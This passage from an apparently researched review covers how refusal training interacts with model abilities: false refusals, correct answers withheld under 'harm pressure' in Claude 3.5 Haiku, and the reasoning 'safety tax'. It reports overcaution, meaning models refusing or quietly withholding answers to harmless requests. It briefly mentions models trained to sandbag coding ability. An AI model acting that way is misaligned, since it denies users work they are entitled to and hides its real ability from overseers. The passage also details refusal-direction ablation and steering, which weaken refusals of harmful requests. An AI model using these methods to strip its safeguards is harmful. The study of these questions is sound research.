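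These heads might also matter for mathematics. The tokens that close the thinking have to collect information from earlier text, and the heads that do this could carry the result of a calculation into the reply as well as weaken a refusal. Yin and colleagues warn that ablation may harm other tasks because different kinds of information overlap in the same activations. They report MMLU-Pro and ARC-C scores for models after safety fine-tuning, but not after head ablation, so whether ablation causes this harm remains untested in their work. Researchers could ablate the heads on AIME problems and compare the answer at the end of the thinking with the answer in the reply. If only the reply were wrong, the heads would probably be carrying the answer forward, and if both were wrong, the damage would have started earlier.

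## A small transformer trained to refuse one of two tasks

In a released chat model, researchers can't choose whether refusal shares components with another skill, which makes the effect of sharing hard to isolate. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by training tiny transformers from scratch. They taught each one two tasks, in an order that led it to use either the same components for both or largely separate ones. They then trained it to refuse one task and measured how often it also refused the other.

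### Two tasks and two training orders

Each transformer has two layers, four attention heads per layer, and about 400,000 parameters. A prompt contains four solved examples, each a string of five symbols followed by an answer, and then a fifth string for the model to answer. In the copy-first task, the answer is the first symbol, so after kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o and vutpl:v, the answer to jaegm is j. In the copy-last task, the answer is the last symbol, which for jaegm is m. The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

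In the balanced order, the two tasks were equally common throughout pre-training. In the imbalanced order, 90% of the early prompts were copy-last, and the mix shifted gradually to half and half. All 100 models trained in the imbalanced order learned to solve both tasks on new prompts, but only 22 of the 100 trained in the balanced order did. The others mostly memorised the training prompts and guessed between the first and last symbols on new ones.

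The gradual shift wasn't essential, because a constant 85:15 mix and a copy-first order also worked. In the successful orders, the models learned one task before the other.

The refusal experiments used only models that scored at least 90% on both tasks. All of the imbalanced models met this threshold, but only 22 of the balanced ones did. Those 22 are unusual for their group, so they may differ from the imbalanced models in other ways too.

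### Shared and separate components

Bruijns and colleagues mean-ablated the second layer's attention before any refusal training. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, roughly what a model would score if it copied the symbol from a randomly chosen end of the string.

In the imbalanced models, the same ablation left copy-last accuracy at 99.1% but cut copy-first accuracy to 2.06%. A model that always copied the last symbol would score about 2% on copy-first, because the first and last symbols of a string match that often when symbols are chosen at random from 50. Copy-last therefore looks like a default that the model learned first, which the second layer's attention overrides when the examples show copy-first.

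Activation patching gave more detail. The researchers made a second version of each prompt by changing the answers in the four examples to fit the other task. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back when they patched in one component from the original run. They tested the attention keys (which help determine where a head reads from), the attention values (which determine what it copies), and the input to the MLP.

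| Second-layer component restored | Balanced, copy-first (% recovered) | Balanced, copy-last (%) | Imbalanced, copy-first (%) | Imbalanced, copy-last (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention keys | 99.8 | 99.3 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
| Attention values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Keys and values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MLP input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

In the balanced models, the keys accounted for nearly all of the recovery on both tasks, and the MLP input accounted for almost none. In the imbalanced models, copy-first depended more on the keys, and copy-last depended more on the MLP.

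The separation in the imbalanced models is only partial, and their results for the keys and the MLP input varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 points across models. Restoring the keys and values together fully recovered copy-last, even though ablating the whole attention block had hardly affected it. The block is therefore sufficient for copy-last but not necessary. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer's attention already writes the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP can read it.

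### Refusal of the permitted task

For refusal training, the researchers replaced the correct answers on one task with a special refusal token. Prompts from that task made up 90% of the training data. The other 10% came from the permitted task and kept their normal answers.

Both groups of models learned to refuse the chosen task. The imbalanced models rarely refused the permitted task at any point. The balanced models refused it much more often early in training, then largely recovered. This happened whichever task the researchers chose for refusal. The paper plots the false refusal rates but doesn't give the numbers. It does report how closely their peak followed the specialisation of the components.

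The researchers measured specialisation by ablating each component, taking the difference between the model's accuracy on the two tasks, and adding up the absolute differences. Based on the average scores above, second-layer attention would contribute 97 points in the imbalanced models (99.1 − 2.06) and 9 in the balanced ones (51.9 − 42.9).

Across runs of the two-layer model with many training settings, specialisation had a correlation of −0.70 with the peak rate of false refusal. In four-layer models, the correlation was only −0.21. Squaring these correlations shows that specialisation accounts for about half of the variation in peak false refusal between two-layer models, but only 4% between four-layer ones. One possible reason is that a deeper model has more ways to separate two tasks without dedicating a whole attention block or MLP to either.

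The correlations also pool both training orders, so they partly repeat the original comparison between the two groups. A few balanced models became specialised under certain settings and also had fewer false refusals, which is more informative than the correlations.

#### Why the false refusals rise and then fall

Similar activations on the two tasks could explain the spill-over. Bruijns and colleagues compared the residual stream on pairs of prompts that differed only in the task. Before refusal training, the cosine similarity within a pair was close to 1 in the balanced models and close to 0 in the imbalanced ones.

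Suppose the model's refusal score is u·x, where x is the activation and u is a vector that training can change. A training step on a refused prompt with activation x₁ adds a small multiple of x₁ to u:

u′ = u + ηx₁

For a permitted prompt with activation x₂, the refusal score then rises by η(x₁·x₂). If both activations have length 1, this is η times their cosine similarity. The permitted prompt receives 95% of the increase for x₁ when the similarity is 0.95, and 5% when it is 0.05. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real training changes every layer, not just u.

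Each training example from the permitted task lowers the refusal token's logit in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gives that token, so these examples have little effect on refusal until the model starts to refuse them. This would explain why false refusals in the balanced models first rose and then fell.

The recovery depends on examples of the permitted task in the training data. Safety training data for chat models may include many everyday instructions but few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which could be why the models' false refusals often persist.

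### How refusal uses the task circuit

The researchers ran a second patching experiment to find the components responsible for refusal in the trained models. For a model that had learned to refuse copy-first, they took a copy-first prompt and changed the answers in its examples to fit copy-last. They then checked whether patching in one component from the run on the original prompt made the model refuse.

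In the balanced models, the second layer's attention keys triggered refusal of either task, while the MLP had no effect. In the imbalanced models, the keys, the values and the MLP all contributed. Refusal therefore depended on the components that had mattered most for the tasks before refusal training. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that the training builds refusal on the existing circuit rather than only changing how the model converts its final activations into an answer.

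The experiment shows this more clearly for recognising the task than for producing the refusal. The two prompts differ only in the answers in their examples, so the patch mainly transfers information about which task applies. A model that refuses only one task needs this information, wherever it produces the refusal token. In a separate measurement, the second layer's components contributed most to the refusal token's logit, which suggests that this layer also produces at least part of the refusal.

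*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), an earlier synthetic study, reports that safety training created something more like a new component, a specialised transformation in the MLPs that was active mainly on unsafe inputs. The study's inputs combined a task such as "design" with a concept such as "cycle" or "bomb", so a single word could mark a request as unsafe. In the copying experiment, no symbol marks the refused task, so the model has to compare the examples to identify it. Refusal training may reuse a task circuit mainly when that circuit holds the information needed to decide what to refuse.

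### Restoring a task by ablation

Bruijns and colleagues didn't try to restore the permitted task by ablating refusal components. By the end of training there was little left to restore, so a test would need a balanced model saved when its false refusals peaked.

Ablating the second layer's attention in that model would probably not help. It might stop the refusals, but the same ablation cut accuracy on both tasks to about half before refusal training. Removing only the refusal direction would be a better test, because the attention could still identify the task. A simpler check would be to ignore the refusal token and see whether the next most probable token is the correct answer.

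Experiments that didn't involve refusal suggest that such a test could succeed. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built small transformers that could count one letter in a string, then trained them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, for example, a model can get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding two.

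In such cases, the models often kept the original skill and learned a small change on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model use the original skill again and lose the new one. A little more training on the original data also brought the original skill back quickly. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories and then trained further.

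Their conclusion covers later training with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pre-training. The refusal training used a rate 30 times lower, so the balanced models may still have been able to do the permitted task while wrongly refusing it. The models' recovery fits this explanation, but they were being trained on the permitted task at the time, so some of the improvement could have come from relearning it.

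### From copying symbols to chat models

Based on the copying experiment, refusal training should spill over onto a skill that shares components with a refused task. Coding should therefore be more vulnerable than arithmetic, because harmful and harmless programs require many of the same skills, whereas few of the requests that models learn to refuse mainly involve arithmetic. Chu and colleagues measured a weak refusal signal on GSM8K problems, which fits this prediction, but they didn't measure the signal on coding problems.

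*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some indirect support from larger models. It examined the wording left in harmful training prompts after the openly harmful words are removed. In chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to those for this wording than harmless requests it accepted did. This matches the role of similarity in the copying experiment, but similar activations don't show that two tasks use the same components.

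False refusals can also depend on the task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, using text that sounded dangerous. In the middle layers, activations for wrongly refused requests lay close to those for accepted requests of the same kind, and the direction between them differed from task to task. Ablating the refusal direction for harmful requests lowered false refusals from 55% to 25%, so false refusals and refusals of harmful requests overlap only partly. The study didn't examine the model before safety training, so it can't show that refusal spread through circuits the tasks already shared.

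The order of training also matters in larger models. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) introduced safety data at the start of pre-training, or after 20% or 60% of it. Introducing it earlier generally made the models' safety more robust without increasing false refusals, and made safe and harmful examples easier to separate in the activations. But the copying experiment suggests that better separation should reduce false refusals. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found that how models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters acquired a skill affected how well they kept it through later training. Their study concerns skills that weaken, whereas the model in the copying experiment wrongly refuses to use a skill.

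In their second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues used an artificial language of short personal profiles, with rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". They pre-trained four-layer models on a mixture of profiles that followed the rules and profiles that broke them, then trained them only on profiles that followed the rules. For some models, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout pre-training. For others, the share rose from 5% to 80%, also averaging 40%. The study did not test natural language.

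After the final training, both groups almost always followed the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt directly tested a rule, the models that had started with few rule-breaking profiles were less likely to break it. Models trained in the reverse order, with the share of rule-breaking profiles falling from 80% to 5%, were about as likely to break the rules as those that had seen 80% throughout. In the copying experiment, the order of the tasks didn't matter, so the two results may have different causes. The language experiment didn't involve refusal, so it doesn't test whether refusal spreads to other tasks.

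The copying tasks may also exaggerate how much ordinary skills interfere with each other. Their correct answers differ for almost every string, so the model almost always has to choose between the tasks. A chat model rarely has to choose between solving a sum and answering a harmful request. It also has many more layers in which to separate the two, and specialisation predicted false refusal much less well with four layers than with two. Since the small transformer refuses with a single token, the experiment can't show what happens when a model starts to answer and refuses later, or hides a correct answer in a reply that doesn't look like a refusal.

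## Correct answers withheld under a refusal signal

A refusal signal can lead a model to give a wrong answer without refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1%), an effect they call harm pressure.

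Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, not a small open one. Anthropic hasn't published its size or weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the work. The results are also preliminary. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat these updates like early experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

Guessing would give a score of 50%, with a standard error of 4.4 points, so 48.1% is no different from chance. Always picking the wrong option to mislead a dangerous user would give a score close to 0%. The statement therefore seems to block the right answer more than it promotes the wrong one. The total score doesn't show whether the model was close to guessing on every question, or reliably right on half of them and reliably wrong on the rest.

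### Where the right answer is lost

Goel and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the harmful statement changes which option the model treats as correct. To check this, they used a dictionary of features similar to those from a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary includes a feature that is normally active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. This feature was weaker after the harmful statement, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the information about which option was right had mostly survived.

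Alternatively, the model might select the right option as usual and a later component, such as the final MLP, reverse the choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. If the reversal happened later, these answer-selection heads would still attend mostly to the right option. Instead, they attended to both options about equally, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

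That left the possibility that refusal features interfere with the answer-selection heads themselves. A head gives each earlier token a score, which is the dot product of two vectors:

score = query · key

The query comes from the token that attends, and the key comes from the token it might attend to. Each vector is roughly a sum of contributions from features, so the attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of query and key features. Positive terms increase attention to a token and negative terms reduce it.

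Normally, a query feature for needing an answer and the key feature for the correct answer produce a large positive term in the attention score. This term is still present under harm pressure, but other pairs of features compete with it. The researchers call one of the competing query features "refuse and redirect" because it is active in ordinary text where an assistant notices harm in a request and offers something else. It interacts negatively with key features that are active on harmful phrases, but barely interacts with the correct-answer feature. It therefore seems to lower attention to the correct option because that option looks harmful in context, rather than because it is correct.

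In an answer-selection head, the interaction between the refuse-and-redirect feature and the harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. This is weaker evidence than the results of changing the refuse-and-redirect feature. A dictionary of 10,000 features has 100 million possible pairs, and if their interactions followed a bell curve, about 34,000 of them would be at least that far below the average. The researchers also chose the refuse-and-redirect feature because it interacted strongly.

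### Steering accuracy back to 93%

Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Using the score without the harmful statement as the original, the recovery fraction is

(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 0.87

General damage to the model can't easily explain this result, because damage would push accuracy on two-choice questions towards 50%. The steering also probably didn't work by making the model ignore the harmful statement altogether, because the researchers got the same result when they steered only the queries of some middle-layer heads, so the rest of the model could still process the statement. After steering, the answer-selection heads again attended mainly to the right option.

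The correct-answer feature favoured the right option in 93% of cases, and steering also restored accuracy to 93%. If the remaining 7% are the same questions in both cases, steering restored every answer that the model still represented correctly. The update doesn't compare the two sets of questions.

The harm-detection features gave less consistent results. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, a recovery fraction of 0.63. The harm-detection feature also had to be steered at more layers, and earlier ones, than the refuse-and-redirect feature.

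An invented example shows how this asymmetry could arise. Suppose the correct-answer feature contributes 3 to the score of the right option and 1.5 to the score of the wrong one. After the harmful statement, three harm-detection features are active on the right option, and each lowers that option's score by 1.

| Situation | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Option with more attention |
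| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harmful statement | 3 | 1.5 | Right |
| Harmful statement | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1.5 | Wrong |
| Refuse-and-redirect feature removed | 3 | 1.5 | Right |
| One harm-detection feature removed from right option | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.5 | Wrong |
| Strong harm signal added to wrong option | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | Right |

Removing the refuse-and-redirect feature removes all the negative terms, while removing one harm-detection feature leaves the other two in place. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than refuse-and-redirect is. They also found that the refuse-and-redirect feature interacts with parts of the activations their dictionary fails to capture, so the account is incomplete.

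The base model scored 100% even with the harmful statement, so harm pressure appeared during post-training. It isn't known whether post-training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. The second possibility would fit Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests along the refusal direction.

The mechanism may also apply outside multiple-choice questions. The researchers found similar interactions when a user listed medical symptoms and the model suggested seeing a doctor, and when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

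Harm pressure is good evidence that a model can withhold an ability, though only in one model so far. It doesn't show that safety training reduced the ability, because the same model scores 100% without the harmful statement. The recovery fraction of 0.87 compares one model's scores on two kinds of prompt, not its scores before and after safety training.

### Knowledge behind refusals in small models

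Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a test of 3,668 four-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and asked every question both with its options and, several times, without them. Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%, but both models almost always chose an option when given the list.

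When given four options, the models picked the right one about as often for questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as for questions they never refused. A refusal therefore doesn't indicate that a model lacks the knowledge. But recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. For the open-ended questions, the researchers measured only whether the models refused, so the results don't show whether they could have written correct answers.

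They then estimated at each layer what the model was about to output. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions rose sharply between layers 15 and 18. On open-ended questions that the model often refused, the probability of a refusal token rose slowly from layer 11 to layer 25. The same questions produced less refusal signal when they came with answer options. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended versions and 0.035 to 0.038 for the multiple-choice ones, compared with 0.03 for harmless prompts.

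Ablating the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged in Llama. At least for this kind of question, the direction doesn't seem to carry the knowledge or help select the answer. This is a more specific test than total MMLU accuracy because the model often refuses to answer these questions in open-ended form.

The researchers also ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, using questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly when given options. The average probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. Refusal and answer selection therefore seem to compete in Llama, as they do in Claude, but here answer selection is usually stronger. The experiment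 didn't show the same competition in Qwen, where the probability of a refusal token stayed near zero after the ablation.

Harm pressure also requires the model to represent which answer is correct separately from whether it will decline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this in Llama 3.2 3B, which declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in one test of general facts. In that study, simple classifiers predicted from the model's activations whether it would decline, with accuracy 18 to 25 points higher than the best prediction from the prompt alone. Among questions the model did answer, the activations also contained information about whether the answer was right. The study doesn't show whether the model had the right answer to the questions it declined, and none of these refusals concerned safety.

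### Refusals of harmless requests

False refusals are a more common way for small models to withhold an ability. A model that can explain how to stop a program may refuse when the user asks how to "kill" a Python process. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model can refuse a request even when its activations at the end of the request correctly represent it as harmless. The refusal signal appears mainly on the tokens between the request and the reply. Under harm pressure, too, a model's reply can fail to reflect information that the model represents correctly.

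Wang and colleagues reduced false refusals by ablating the false-refusal direction after subtracting its overlap with the direction for harmful requests. Some false refusals remained because a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Llama-2-7B, for example, still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. When the researchers subtracted less of the overlap, it answered, but most of the models then also complied with harmful requests more often. Llama-2-13B was the exception, because its two directions were already well separated.

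A later method, from *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), steers the model according to the task in the prompt. The researchers tested tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on text that sounded dangerous. The method uses the model's activations to identify a task that the developer has listed as harmless, then steers them towards those typical of answered prompts for that task. If it can't identify a listed task with enough confidence, it doesn't steer the model.

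Three of the same researchers later compared this method with ablation of the ordinary refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Maskey and colleagues reported in 2026 how both interventions affected refusals of harmful requests, which the 2025 paper's main results had left out. The table shows each score from the three studies before and after the intervention.

| Model and intervention | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
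| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B, separated direction ablated | 39.1 → 25.8 | 96.8 → 97.7 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, separated direction ablated | 72.7 → 52.4 | 96.9 → 93.9 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, separated direction ablated | 85.2 → 34.4 | 98.4 → 94.6 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, task-specific steering (2025) | 8.1 → 3.0 | Not in main results | 28.4 → 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, task-specific steering (2025) | 17.8 → 4.8 | Not in main results | 46.6 → 46.6 |
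| Llama-3.1-8B, task-specific steering (2026) | 55 → 0 | 65 → 30 | Not in main results |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction ablated (2026) | 55 → 25 | 65 → 20 | Not in main results |

False refusal rates aren't comparable between studies. Wang and colleagues used prompts that other researchers had selected because they tend to trigger false refusals, while the 2025 figures cover a mix of tasks, some of which the models rarely refused. In the first three rows, a harmful request counts as "refused" if the reply didn't fully comply.

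Ablating the separated direction gives the best balance in the table. Llama-2-7B refused far fewer harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy barely changed. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, which is only about five more of the 128 test requests, but compliance also rose slightly on a second set of 100. The benefit was smaller in the other models. Assuming each model would have answered every harmless request before safety training, the recovery fraction is 0.60 for Llama-2-7B, 0.34 for Gemma-7B and 0.28 for Llama-3-8B.

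Task-specific steering stopped all the false refusals in the 2026 test, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests by more than half. Ablating the ordinary refusal direction left some false refusals in place and reduced refusals of harmful requests even further. In the models that Joad and colleagues tested, ablating the safety direction brought both false refusals and safety refusals close to zero. Only some methods can reduce false refusals with little effect on other refusals.

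Changing a single component doesn't seem to be enough to stop most refusals. When Maskey and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, even the strongest heads stopped only 3 of 49 false refusals. None of the 15 heads they tested changed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. They conclude that many components across several layers contribute to refusal.

#### Whether the new answers are any good

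The unchanged MMLU scores under task-specific steering are weak evidence that it does no damage. The method is designed to act only on prompts classified as one of the listed tasks, so it may hardly have acted on the MMLU questions. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B at the same few layers on every prompt, MMLU accuracy fell from 46.6% to 39.2%, and false refusals fell only from 17.8% to 16.7%. A stronger version reduced false refusals to 7.0%, with MMLU accuracy at 43.7%.

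Some replies under this stronger version counted as direct answers even though they were useless. A translation into Nepali was garbled, and the model answered a request for sentiment analysis by repeating one word. Removing the refusal had not restored the ability to do these tasks. None of the three studies reports how many of the newly answered requests were answered correctly, so their false-refusal rates measure whether the models answer more directly than how well they answer.

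Scores on general benchmarks can also rise because a model refuses more. Wang and colleagues added the direction for refusing harmful requests back to Llama-2-7B and found that its TruthfulQA score could rise from 45.3 to 64.6, while its accuracy on MMLU and ARC-C fell. The model had become more cautious and declined more questions, which TruthfulQA rewards. A test that gives credit for refusals can't measure how much ability an ablation restores.

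Despite these gaps, safety training clearly hadn't removed the abilities in question. A model that refuses to translate an alarming sentence can still translate an ordinary one. In the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the harmless requests without alarming content, before or after ablation. The successful interventions restored access to an ability on prompts where a refusal had blocked it.

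### How much arithmetic and code refusal could hide

Ordinary programming requests rarely trigger a refusal. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports one wrongful refusal in 1,547 replies to solvable coding tasks, across 17 models. If refusals were equally rare on MBPP, stopping all of them would raise the score by less than 0.1 points. A larger gain would need another explanation, such as wrong answers given while a refusal signal is active, a change in how the model formats its code, or an effect unrelated to refusal.

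The instructions around a task can make refusals more common. *SkillShield* (2026) describes security instructions for coding assistants and tests them on 731 harmless software tasks. Most versions led to refusals on less than 1% of the tasks, but one, built from examples of past security failures, led Qwen3 to refuse 16.3%. The model's weights didn't change, so it would attempt the refused tasks again if the developer removed the instructions.

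Ablation would have more withheld answers to restore on tests with alarming wording. *PurpCode* (2025) uses two such tests. One has 750 harmless requests for code that could look like part of a cyberattack, and the other, a new set called XSCode, has 589 shorter ones. A model fails on XSCode if it refuses or writes insecure code, so researchers would need to separate these failures before using the score to measure withheld ability. None of the three studies that reduced false refusals used either test.

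The closest result involving code comes from *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which reports that changing activations can restore coding ability in models deliberately trained to hide it. In these models, however, the ability is hidden by a lock added by that training, not by refusal.

No small-model study seems to have repeated the harm-pressure result with arithmetic or code. Claude's answers returned in a test that only required choosing between two options, and most of the small-model evidence concerns translation, sentiment analysis and general requests. The copying-task transformers wrongly refused a task they had learned, but nobody tried to restore it by ablation. Even a successful repeat with arithmetic would explain little about a fall in GSM8K scores after safety training, because GSM8K problems don't include a statement of harmful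 intent and, as Chu and colleagues found, produce little refusal signal.

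## Reasoning lost during safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models before and after training them to refuse, and found that their scores fell. This measures the loss directly, unlike false refusals and harm pressure, which can hide an ability but don't show that safety training lowered a model's scores. The models tested have 32 billion parameters, so they aren't small, but a later study found a similar loss in a model with 7 billion.

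### Two ways of teaching refusal

The three models (s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B) all come from the same Qwen chat model, which other groups had trained to reason at length. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the thinking before each refusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the thinking before each refusal is long, varied and about the request. Neither dataset, as they used it, included harmless requests.

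The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
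| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful replies but lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points the model had gained from reasoning training. The model solved 214 fewer problems on MATH500 alone, so noise can't explain the loss. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, with the model solving 3 fewer AIME problems, 14 fewer GPQA questions and 21 fewer MATH500 problems. Only the MATH500 loss exceeds two standard errors of the difference, and it does so narrowly.

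DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of the other two models by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making the model any safer, but lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text resembled its own output. But its rate of harmful replies also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may have changed it less.

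### Telling the causes apart

Several changes could produce a safety tax. Training might overwrite weights that the model uses for mathematics. The model might learn to cut its reasoning short, or its solutions might drift towards the style of the safety data. Refusal could also spread to harmless problems. Three measurements on the mathematics problems would help separate these causes.

| Cause | Length of solutions | Refusals | Accuracy on attempted problems |
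| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwritten weights | Little change | Rare | Lower |
| Shorter thinking | Shorter | Rare | Lower, especially on problems with many steps |
| Shift in style | Longer or shorter | Rare | Lower, in replies that resemble the safety data |
| Leaked refusal | Shorter, because refusals are short | Common | Little change |

Researchers should compare a safety-trained model's accuracy on the problems it attempts with the original model's accuracy on the same problems. If the safety-trained model refuses mainly the hard problems, its accuracy on the rest will look good because those problems are easier.

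Huang and colleagues report none of these measurements for mathematics, but their scores suggest that shorter thinking probably doesn't explain the whole loss. If DirectRefusal had only stopped s1.1-32B from thinking at length, the model might have returned to roughly the level of the Qwen chat model, which solved 65.2% of MATH500. Instead, s1.1-32B fell to 48.8%.

In one example, s1.1-32B was asked for "the f word" in Spanish and found a swear word beginning with f. After SafeChain training, it thought for less time and concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent. It is hard to tell from the reply whether the model reasoned less well or withheld the word without openly refusing.

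### Distribution shift in a 7-billion-parameter model

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss to the style of the safety data. Other models or people usually write the examples, and the text can differ greatly from what the model in training would write. They call this difference a distribution gap. To reduce it, they asked the model to rewrite the thinking and the refusals in its own words before it was trained on them. They kept the original text when a rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task.

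They tested this on s1.1-7B, using DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% across GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Safety data | Average after training on original text (%) | Average after training on rewritten text (%) | Difference (points) | Share of the loss avoided (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
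| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 30.2 | 77 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 3.4 | 20 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 21.2 | 58 |

The paper's summary gives the DirectRefusal improvement as "+30.2%", but this is a difference in percentage points, and the relative improvement is 163%. Even with rewritten data, the model scored 9.1 to 15.5 points lower than before safety training.

In a published example from DirectRefusal, the rewritten thinking is "For safety, I must not answer this question." This is about as short as the original, so short thinking in the training data doesn't seem to be enough to cause the full loss. But rewriting also replaces one fixed sentence with many different ones, so the model may have done better because it no longer learned a single stock reply, regardless of whose style the text was in. Rewriting helped least on STAR-1, where the thinking was already long and varied.

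Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of DirectRefusal data. As they increased it to 600 examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's MATH500 solutions became less like those it produced before safety training. They then kept the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so results may vary considerably between training runs.

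These experiments show that the safety data affect the model's performance at mathematics, but the similarity scores are weak evidence of how. The scores compare the model's solutions before and after training, so a model that refuses a problem or breaks down halfway will score low on both similarity and accuracy, whatever the cause.

#### Signs of leaked refusal

Xie and colleagues found that the trained models often repeated stock sentences from the safety data when answering harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. They say this also explains why the wording of the MATH500 solutions had changed so much. If so, the models were producing refusal sentences on mathematics problems, and part of the measured safety tax reflected ability they still had but didn't show.

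Refusals of harmless problems probably don't explain the entire loss in reasoning accuracy. After training with DirectRefusal, MATH500 accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. If refusals alone caused this drop, the model must have refused about 87% of the problems (1 − 10.2/81.4). It refused only about half of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and ordinary mathematics should trigger fewer refusals than those prompts. The model might also open with the stock sentence and then attempt an answer without working through the problem.

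The R1-ACT results point to another kind of leak, in which the model may have learned to leave its final answer empty even on harmless questions. It scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing would give at least 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Of the 959 examples in R1-ACT, 859 are harmful requests with the final answer left empty.

The test conditions also affected the scores. The researchers limited thinking and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens, which could cut off long solutions. This may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro before safety training, compared with 57.4% for the Qwen chat model it came from. The measured loss in reasoning can also differ between studies. After training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues measured 74.4% on MATH500, while Huang and colleagues had measured 48.8%, though both groups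 got the same GPQA score.

#### Ten examples are enough for refusal

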